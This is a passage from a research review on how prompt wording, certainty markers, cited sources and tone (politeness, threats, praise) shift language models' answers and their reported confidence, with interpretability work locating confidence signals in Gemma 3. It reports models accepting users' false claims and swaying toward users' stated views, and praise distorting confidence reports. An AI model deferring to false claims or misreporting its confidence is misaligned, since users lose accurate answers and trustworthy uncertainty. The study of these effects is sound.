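Zhou and colleagues also put percentages from 0% to 100% into seven of their phrases and tested them on 50 questions from each dataset. The percentages did not match the accuracy of the answers. After "I'm 90% sure it's", for example, Davinci got 57% of the TriviaQA questions right. Accuracy usually peaked when the percentage was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations of phrase and dataset, the correct answer had a lower probability with 100% than with 90%.

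This may be because people rarely use "100%" literally. In a sample of 100 uses from the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty.

A similar drop occurs in much newer models on a different task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, including six levels of confidence. For the five largest models, accuracy was at least 73% at every confidence level from 0% to 80%. At 100% confidence, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when X was false, but by less than five when X was true.

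The models often seem to answer the wrong question, checking whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check the facts, average accuracy on false claims across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48% to 81%. Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37%. So a certainty marker can change an answer by changing which question the model answers. But more certain wording does not always have a larger effect. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember".

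Many models can interpret uncertainty words when asked directly. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models what probability a speaker had in mind when using words such as "probably". Seven of the ten models gave numbers similar to people's. But the models' numbers also depended on whether the speaker's statement was true, which suggests they mixed their own knowledge into their estimate of the speaker's belief.

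### Nineteen ways to state a false claim

In Zhou and colleagues' prompts, the marker comes before an answer that the model has yet to write. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, attach it to a complete and false claim instead. They state each claim in 19 ways, which vary its form, source, certainty or tone:

| What varies | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
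| Form | Plain statement, background mention, supposition, counterfactual, conditional, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Source | Authority, another person's belief, hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." |
| Certainty | Strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Tone | Formal, informal, poetic, social media, child-directed, emotional, sarcastic | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

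The claims come from PopQA, which covers facts such as capitals, authors and genres. Du and colleagues chose facts with only one correct answer and replaced that answer with another of the same type. About 3,460 facts and 19 types gave nearly 66,000 items. They tested 18 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were their instruction-tuned versions.

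After each claim, the model answers two separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" It has followed the context if it answers no and then yes, and its memory if it answers yes and then no. Asking both questions keeps a model that tends to say "no" to everything from appearing to resist the claim. Du and colleagues also ask both questions without the claim and keep only the facts for which the model gets both right, which ensures that a false claim contradicts what the model already knew.

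The *context-following rate*, or CFR, is then

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{N_{\text{context}}}{N_{\text{context}} + N_{\text{memory}}}$$

where $N_{\text{context}}$ and $N_{\text{memory}}$ are the numbers of items on which the model followed the context and its memory. The formula leaves out inconsistent pairs of answers. Imagine that a model follows the context on 30 items out of 100, follows its memory on 20 and says yes to both questions on the other 50. Its CFR is 60%, although it fully adopted the false claim in only 30% of cases.

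Du and colleagues test which of the 19 types are most persuasive by ranking them by CFR within each model, averaging the ranks across models and comparing the averages with those from random shuffling. In the conference proceedings version, commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority rank significantly higher than chance, and weak certainty ranks significantly lower.

In a revised version, Du and colleagues use ten templates for each type and drop two small base models that knew less than a tenth of the facts. The same four results hold. Child-directed language, formal language and suppositions also rank significantly higher than chance, while counterfactuals, questions and reports of another person's belief rank significantly lower. Appeals to authority are persuasive in both versions. The earlier list of authorities included Wikipedia and "a random guy on the street", while the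 revised list matches sources to the subject, such as the British Library for authors.

Model size and family also mattered. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally followed false claims less often. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger prior beliefs. This fits Bayes' rule, since the same evidence should change fewer answers when the prior odds are higher, but they did not measure the strength of each model's prior. The instruction-tuned Qwen models often followed false claims at every size, while Llama models generally did so least among models of similar size.

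Base models usually followed false claims at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. For Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Gemma 12B, the difference was largest for claims with certainty markers. Qwen3-8B was an exception and followed false claims 18 percentage points more often after instruction tuning. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to pay more attention to instructions in the prompt. That would seem to make tuned models follow a claim in the prompt more often, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

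### What strong certainty did

Claims with words such as "definitely" do not rank significantly above or below chance in either version of Du and colleagues' study. Strong certainty could still have an effect, because the test only detects types of claim that rank consistently high or low across models. Weak certainty, by contrast, clearly makes a claim less persuasive. The reason for the difference may be that a plain statement already sounds certain. Adding "definitely" to "The capital of France is London" changes little, whereas replacing "is" with "might be" makes the claim much weaker.

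Certainty has a clearer effect on questions without a fixed answer. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models to judge personal disputes, choose the better of two answers and take sides on debate questions. Before the model replied, the user suggested one option or rejected it, with low, medium or high certainty. Their score compares how often the model chose the option in the two cases:

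$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{option chosen} \mid \text{user suggests it})}{P(\text{option chosen} \mid \text{user rejects it})}$$

A score of 0 means the user's view made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model chose the option ten times as often when the user suggested it. Overall, scores rose with certainty. For Mistral Large 3 on personal disputes, plain statements scored 0.54 at low certainty, 0.68 at medium and 0.70 at high, so most of the increase came between low and medium. Commands had the strongest effect, and they were also among the strongest in Du and colleagues' study. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, while questions stayed near zero.

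Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception to this trend on debate questions, moving away from the user's view when the user was highly certain (average score −0.35). Still, the results suggest that strong certainty matters more when a model has little prior knowledge to weigh against the user's view. Du and colleagues kept only facts that the model already knew, which makes "definitely" less likely to change its answers.

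### Why the two main studies do not conflict

Zhou and colleagues found that citing a source raises accuracy compared with other phrases, while Du and colleagues found that it makes models more likely to accept a falsehood. We would expect both results if models treat cited sources as reliable. "Wikipedia says it's" leaves the answer open, and text that follows such a phrase is usually correct, so the phrase makes the right answer more likely. "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London" supplies a wrong answer, so treating the source as reliable makes the model more likely to accept London.

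The results for certainty are compatible for a similar reason. "I'm certain it's" does not support any particular answer, so its likelihood ratio for Paris against London is 1. Accuracy falls after such phrases because they disturb how the model completes the sentence, not because the model treats confident speakers as less reliable. "The capital of France is definitely London" does support an answer, and how much weight it deserves depends on the speaker. Results from one kind of prompt therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of the same words in the other kind. The older GPT models and the newer open-weight ones may also differ, but the difference in prompts is enough to explain the results.

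### Sources with a known track record

Neither study gives a likelihood ratio for its sources. Shapira and colleagues come closer by telling models how often a source has been right. They tested two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Each prompt attributed a plausible wrong answer to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

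This is the right direction, but whether the changes were the right size depends on the number of options. If a source is right with probability $r$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, the likelihood ratio for the answer it names, compared with any one rival, is

$$\frac{r\,(k-1)}{1-r}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. With ten options, sources that are right 20%, 50% and 90% of the time have ratios of 2.25, 9 and 81. Even the worst source is some evidence for its answer, because guessing would be right only 10% of the time. With two options, a source that is right 20% of the time has a ratio of 0.25 and is evidence against its answer. A model with prior odds of 99 to 1 for the correct answer should keep it in all of these cases, but one with odds of 20 to 1 should switch when the ratio is 81. Real sources tend to make plausible errors, so a plausible wrong answer deserves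 somewhat less weight than these figures suggest.

Models switched to a suggested answer far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a group of sources in agreement than when it was the user's own opinion. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party such as a friend, even though nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was better informed.

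Other experiments show larger departures from Bayes' rule. Repeating a claim from the same source adds no new evidence, unlike agreement between independent sources, whose likelihood ratios multiply. Yet Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer relative to advice that supported it.

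A model's reported probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other under Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for its probability before and after it receives new information, then uses the model's own starting estimates to calculate what the second probability should have been under Bayes' rule. This method avoids guessing the model's prior, but it relies on reported confidence, which may not match the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

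### What the answers leave open

Zhou and colleagues measured written answers and token probabilities, and Du and colleagues measured yes-or-no replies. If a model answers "yes" to "Is London the capital of France?", these outputs alone don't show whether the claim in the prompt changed what the model represents as true or changed only its answer.

The second explanation is plausible for several of the most persuasive types in Du and colleagues' study. "Suppose London is the capital of France" asks the model to accept a premise, and a reader who understood it might answer the next question with "yes". "Remember that London is the capital of France" is an instruction, and one of the emotional appeals tells the model to "just accept" the claim. A high CFR for these types may show that models follow instructions well. Formal statements and appeals to authority contain no such instruction, so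 obedience is a less likely explanation for their effect. A model may still be reporting what the cited source claims, and only measurements of its hidden states could show whether the source's credibility also affects how it represents the competing answers.

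## How tone and the wording of the request change answers and reported confidence

A *tone cue*, such as praise, rudeness or urgency, carries no evidence about the answer, so its likelihood ratio is 1. For example, insulting or thanking a model does not change the probability that Paris is the capital of France. This makes experiments on tone easier to judge than experiments on cited sources, because the correct effect size is zero.

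### Accuracy after polite and rude prompts

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when the user was rude. They wrote each of 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science in five tones, from very polite to very rude. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no added phrase. The model replied with only a letter. Over ten runs, its average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 82.2% with neutral ones and 84.8% with very rude ones.

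With 50 questions, a gap of four percentage points equals two questions. The significance tests compare ten runs on the same questions, so they show that the difference repeats on those questions, but not that it would hold for others.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50-question test again in a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, with GPT-4o and three other low-cost models. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

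| Model | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 90% | 88% | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 97.2% | 98% | 98.8% | 98% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The steady rise in GPT-4o's accuracy from polite to rude prompts did not reappear. Accuracy was about the same for very polite and very rude prompts, and lowest for neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano got nearly everything right, which left little room for tone to matter.

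The second part of the study used 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and added two more extreme tones, flattering and threatening. The flattering prompts called the model the greatest of human inventions, for example, and one of the threatening prompts was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
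|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 79.8% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Accuracy varied across tones by about two points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11 points for GPT-5-nano and 12 for Flash Lite. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5-nano its lowest.

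The evidence is strongest for Flash Lite. Its answers were nearly identical on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared tones question by question, which better predicts how the model would do on new questions. It did significantly worse with flattering, threatening and very rude prompts than with neutral ones. The smaller differences for the other tones were not significant.

Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. A threat might, for example, trigger longer thinking in one model and safety checks in another. They call this speculative because they could not observe the models' internals. A simpler explanation for some of the lost accuracy might be scoring, since a script that looks for an answer letter would presumably mark a reply wrong if the model responded to the threat instead of choosing a letter.

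### When the model reasons before answering

The same two researchers later put the 570 questions to the same four models but asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In this study, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, also gave all seven tones an opening phrase of similar length, between 18 and 25 words. The gap between the best and worst tone shrank for three of the models:

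| Model | Gap, letter only | Best tone, letter only | Gap, with reasoning | Best tone, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | Neutral | 1.2 points | Rude |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | Polite | 3.0 points | Neutral |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | Threatening | 2.5 points | Neutral |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | Neutral | 0.8 points | Very rude |

The best tone changed for every model. GPT-5-nano, which had lost 11 points after threats, now did slightly better after a threat (86.9%) than after a neutral phrase (86.4%). Reasoning may make answers less dependent on the opening phrase, but the phrases also changed, so it is unclear whether reasoning caused the difference.

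Tone affected the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral phrase and 2,195 after the polite one. GPT-4o's answers were shortest after the rude phrase, but that phrase also told it not to "give any extra text", so rudeness may not be the cause.

Other studies also disagree about which tone works best. Dobariya and Kumar cite earlier work by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 79.1% over eight levels of politeness. Its score was almost the same at the rudest level (76.5%) as at the politest (75.8%). They also summarise *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very friendly prompts generally did better than very rude ones, but the difference was significant only for some humanities subjects, and tone affected Gemini less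 than the other models. On programming tasks, *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) found that neutral prompts gave the most correct results on average across models that included Claude Opus 4.6, and that sarcasm lowered the correctness score by 9%.

Tone can change answers, sometimes by a lot, but no tone reliably helps or harms. The results look more like a general sensitivity to prompt wording, which researchers also find when they change a prompt's format. If rudeness made models more careful, or flattery made them less careful, the effects should be more consistent in direction.

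### Commands that remove hedging

Tone can also change how sure an answer sounds. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) describes a small experiment with 100 questions, half factual ("Who wrote Hamlet?") and half matters of opinion ("Is remote work better than office work?"). GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered all three versions of every question once, giving 900 responses. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded a straight answer with no maybes or qualifiers. GPT-4o-mini then rated the hedging in each response from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

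| Question type | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

A human rater who scored 100 of the responses gave the same score in 67% of cases and was within one point in 92%, so rating errors are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The experiment measured only style, not whether the answers were correct.

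We would expect a model that follows instructions to hedge less when asked to. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them." A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but here it matches the prompt. Similarly, when a user asks for a forecast that reassures the reader, the model may give a more optimistic number simply because the user asked for one. To learn whether a cue changes more than style, researchers need to compare the model's reported confidence with another measure of its confidence.

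### Three ways to compare reports with token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues make this comparison with 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In eight of their ten tasks, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, for example when judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. For these tasks, they use three measures to compare the confidence the model reports with the token probability of its chosen answer.

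*Association* is whether the two kinds of confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next. The main measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

where $v_i$ is the reported confidence on question $i$, $p_i$ is the token probability, and $\bar v$ and $\bar p$ are their averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. *Magnitude agreement* is how close the two numbers are on a common scale from 0 to 1. The third measure is the *calibration* of the reported confidence, which doesn't involve token probabilities at all.

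Suppose a model's answers to four questions have token probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If the model reports confidence of 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, its reports correlate perfectly with the token probabilities but exceed them by an average of 27.5 points. Reports of 65%, 66%, 66% and 65% would differ from the token probabilities by an average of only 10 points, but the correlation would be zero. Which set is better calibrated depends on how many of the answers are right.

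The association is weak. The within-task correlation averages 0.135 across models and prompts, and a correlation of that size means one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

The link looks much stronger when Zhang and colleagues average both kinds of confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt. The correlation between these averages is 0.48, but much of it arises because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both measures than base models. The correlation is 0.26 among base models alone and practically zero among instruction-tuned models. A user deciding which of a model's answers to trust needs the two measures to be linked across individual questions, where the link is weak.

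Instruction tuning affects the three measures differently:

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with token probability (higher is better) | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from token probability (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of reported confidence (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation is not quite statistically significant, but the other two differences are. The correlation can also be high when accuracy is relatively low, as it was on Ruin Names, a task where the model has to spot a humorous misspelling of an artist or film name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both kinds of confidence may reflect how familiar the spelling looks.

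The two remaining tasks require free-form answers, so Zhang and colleagues compare the reports with semantic entropy instead. For ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between reported confidence and agreement among sampled answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, it never exceeded 0.25. Reported confidence can therefore be informative in some cases, despite the weak average for the other eight tasks.

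### Reported confidence as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues describe reported confidence as a *lossy channel*, meaning that some of the information sent through it is lost. If a model reports 9 out of 10 both when its token probability is 60% and when it is 95%, the report can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The more often a model repeats the same few scores, the more information is lost.

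Changes between model versions fit this account. The standard deviation of reported confidence, on the 0-to-10 scale, fell from 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 to 0.71 for its Qwen3 counterpart. The average correlation between reported confidence and token probability also fell, from 0.34 for the Qwen2.5 models to 0.22 for the Qwen3 models. Both the spread and the correlation increased from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

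Confidence reports that vary more can rank answers more usefully and still be far too high. In a regression covering 363 combinations of task, model and prompt, a wider spread of reports went with a higher correlation but also a much greater distance between the reports and the token probabilities.

The spread of reported confidence depends partly on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave base models two worked examples, each with a confidence score, and tried different pairs of scores. When the two example scores were the same, the models' reported scores varied less. When one was very high, the reported scores clustered between 8 and 10. Example scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. The example scores contain no information about the next question, so this is another way that wording can change reported confidence without adding evidence.

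A model's reported confidence can be useful even when it is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when all votes counted equally, 75.3% when they were weighted by confidence on a three-level scale, and 78.3% when they were weighted by confidence scores from 0 to 10.

The lossy-channel account, which treats reported confidence as a degraded copy of the token probability, describes the pattern but doesn't establish its cause. The two could also draw on different information. Some of the loss comes from the token probabilities themselves, because larger instruction-tuned models often give their chosen answers probabilities close to 1, which leaves little variation for reported confidence to follow. Deciding between these explanations requires tracing how the model computes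 its reported confidence.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

To test the effect of a user's attitude, Zhang and colleagues put a short remark at the start of the prompt. Some remarks expressed approval ("You are a genius"), others expressed criticism ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), and others were unrelated to the task ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). They tested three remarks of each kind on eight tasks with three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B). In a further test, they added an instruction to make the reported confidence reflect "the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits".

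| Addition to the prompt | Average reported confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to reflect softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark significantly raised reported confidence and lowered its correlation with token probability. The rise was small, at most 0.38 points out of 10, but the correlation roughly halved after approval and fell nearly as much after criticism.

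Criticism raised reported confidence, although a model that took the remark about its mistakes at face value would have a reason to be less sure. Irrelevant text raised it slightly more than criticism did, so much of the effect may come from having any extra text before the examples rather than from the attitude a remark expresses. Approval raised reported confidence by 0.15 points more than irrelevant text did, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether that difference is significant.

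They also do not report whether the token probabilities changed. The lower correlation shows only that the relationship between the two measures changed. Adding the same amount to every report would not change the correlation, so the reports, the token probabilities or both must have shifted by different amounts on different questions. Low scores may have risen while scores near 10 had no room to rise, which would squeeze the reports into a narrower range. This would fit the lossy-channel account without any change in token probabilities. But the results would fit equally well if the remarks also changed the token probabilities, so they don't establish that tone changes only the model's stated confidence.

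The instruction about softmax probabilities had no significant effect on either measure. This is not surprising for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Even a model that could follow the instruction would need some way to use its own output probabilities when writing the score, because its context contains the prompt and the answer but not the answer's probability.

### What happens without the confidence request

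Asking a model for a confidence score changes the prompt's wording, which could alter the token probabilities that researchers want to compare with the score. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated their eight tasks on all the models without the request. Accuracy did not change significantly. For instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.875 with the request and 0.881 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

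For base models, removing the request for confidence raised the average probability to 0.617, from 0.569 with one prompt template and 0.596 with another. Both differences are statistically significant, but the first template also contained a long instruction that was missing from the version without the request. The second template is the fairer comparison, and with it, asking for confidence lowered the average probability by about two percentage points.

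In Kim and Kang's instruction-tuned models, a similar request had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the average score of a fixed answer by up to seven percentage points. The results may differ because Kim and Kang score the words of a free-form answer, so anything that makes a short answer more natural raises the score. Zhang and colleagues compare only the permitted options with each other, which cancels out any change that affects all the options equally.

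### Rewording the instructions

In some experiments, reported confidence is stable when the prompt changes. Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for confidence scores between 0 and 1 and found that the scores were highly consistent across prompts on 100 randomly selected questions. Both models are much more capable than the three in the attitude test and have extensive training in following instructions, so they may well be less sensitive to wording.

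Xia and colleagues also find little variation. They worded the instruction to answer the question in ten ways but did not reword the request for confidence. When the answer kept the same meaning, reported confidence had an average standard deviation across prompts of about one percentage point on SciQ and two on PopQA, compared with five or six points for the likelihood of the answer.

High stability may only mean that a model reports nearly the same number for everything, so Xia and colleagues also measure *sensitivity*, which is how much confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. For each question, they sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and compare the confidence scores of the largest and smallest groups. They then subtract the variation within the largest group.

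| Measure of confidence | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Reported confidence hardly changes even when the model gives a different answer to the same question. At least one of the two answers is usually wrong, so a useful score should often differ between them. The likelihood varies more with the wording of the instruction than reported confidence does, but it also varies more with the answer and better separates right answers from wrong ones.

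These findings do not contradict the attitude test, because a remark that raises every report by a few points barely changes the correlation between reports before and after the change. Scores can therefore look highly consistent across prompts even when praise has inflated them. If most reports fall between 8 and 10, even small shifts can change their order enough to weaken the correlation with token probability. The experiments also used different models and changed different text. None measured the effect of praise or criticism on both the reports and the token probabilities of a current frontier model.

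Kale's scores were less stable when the model's situation changed. On 783 questions about past facts, access to web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but the ECE of its reported confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The other three models in the study showed the same pattern. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-5's ECE. If 90.7% of the answers are right, even a model that always reports 100% confidence is overconfident by only 9.3 points. GPT-5 must also have reported low confidence in many right answers, unless the calibration figures cover only some of the questions.

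### Phrases in the model's own reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the wording of its reasoning could affect its token probabilities in the same way as a user's wording. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, using seven open models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They let each model reason, added "So, the answer is", and computed the probability of each option. They define "confidence" as the probability of the option the model chose, so their main results are about token probabilities and not the confidence a model reports.

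They first looked for phrases of one to five words that predict this probability, using a form of regression that gives most phrases a weight of zero. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, confidence was higher when the reasoning contained "looking", "options hmm" or "answer wait let", and lower when it contained "perhaps", "consider" or "really stuck". (The method drops common function words, so "answer wait let" may stand for "answer. Wait, let me".) Expressions people use when unsure, such as "um" or "I don't know", were not among the strongest predictors.

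A phrase can predict confidence without affecting it. Phrases that go with low confidence also include "km upstream", "acre" and "selling price", which come from mathematical word problems. The model is probably less sure of its answers to those problems because they are hard, and the words just identify the topic.

Ozaki and colleagues therefore took the five phrases that most strongly predicted high confidence and told the model either to avoid them (suppression) or to use them (injection). If the phrases raise confidence, suppression should lower it and injection should raise it.

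| Model | ECE, unchanged | ECE, suppression | ECE, injection | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, suppression | Accuracy, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
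| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |

Suppression lowered ECE in six of the seven models, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases have a causal effect on confidence. They also write that injection made the models more overconfident, but injection lowered ECE in five of the seven. These opposite instructions improved calibration in the same five models, so the improvement may come from adding an instruction about phrasing rather than from the phrases themselves.

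ECE is also an indirect way to detect a change in confidence. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. If Phi-4 mini was overconfident across the whole range before injection, its average confidence fell from about 95% to at most about 38% afterward, even though the injected phrases were supposed to raise it. In Qwen2.5, suppression nearly doubled the accuracy, which can reduce ECE without any fall in confidence.

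In another test, software subtracts a fixed amount from the logits of the chosen phrases while the model writes its reasoning, making them less likely without adding any instruction to the prompt. This lowered ECE in several models and generally kept accuracy stable. Banning the phrases completely did not consistently improve calibration, and it greatly reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5. The gentler method gives better evidence that the words a model writes affect its later token probabilities.

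Unlike an effect of praise, such an effect is not necessarily an error, because discouraging "wait" may stop a model from checking its work, and the reasoning that follows may then take different steps and support a different answer. To isolate the effect of the word itself, researchers would have to change only that word in the reasoning, much as Kim and Kang change only the prompt when they score the same answer.

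## Where in the network a confidence report is computed

Researchers change hidden states at chosen positions and layers and see which changes alter the model's confidence report. They do this to find out whether the report is a degraded copy of the token probability or draws on different information.

### Readout or evaluation, on request or in advance

Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two accounts of confidence. In a *first-order* account, confidence is a direct readout of the signal that produced the decision. For a language model, that signal is the token probabilities, so a model that gave "Fincher" a 95% probability would report high confidence for that reason alone. In a *second-order* account, a separate computation evaluates the decision and may use other information, so the system can give an answer and then judge it to be wrong.

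Kumaran and colleagues describe two rival hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model computes it only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Under *cached retrieval*, the model computes it while processing the answer, stores it in a hidden state and retrieves it if asked. Knowing when the model computes its confidence doesn't establish what the signal contains, since a stored signal could still be a copy of the token probabilities.

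If a model's confidence reports copied its token probabilities, praise in the prompt that raised the reported confidence should also raise the answer's probability. If a separate computation produces the report, praise could change the reported confidence without changing the answer's probability.

### Following a report through Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model with 62 layers. The model first answered TriviaQA questions. A new prompt then showed it each question with its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model replied with only the class. Its reports were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

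Three positions in this prompt are important:

- The colon before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token.
- The newline straight after the answer.
- The final colon, where the model computes the probabilities for the confidence class.

The request for confidence comes after the newline, so it can't affect the newline's hidden state. If the model uses confidence information from that hidden state in its report, it must have computed the information before it reached the request.

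Linear probes measured how much information each position holds. Kumaran and colleagues trained them to predict the reported confidence $v_i$ on question $i$, and scored the predictions $\hat v_i$ by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average report. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. $R^2$ was about 0.75 at the newline but only about 0.2 at the colon before the answer. Probes also found confidence information at positions that turned out to have no influence on the report, such as the token after the newline, so the main evidence comes from interventions.

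The researchers computed a steering direction by subtracting the average hidden state of 25 low-confidence cases from that of 25 high-confidence cases. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the newline raised the reported confidence, and subtracting it lowered the reported confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the colon before the answer or at the token after the newline had no effect.

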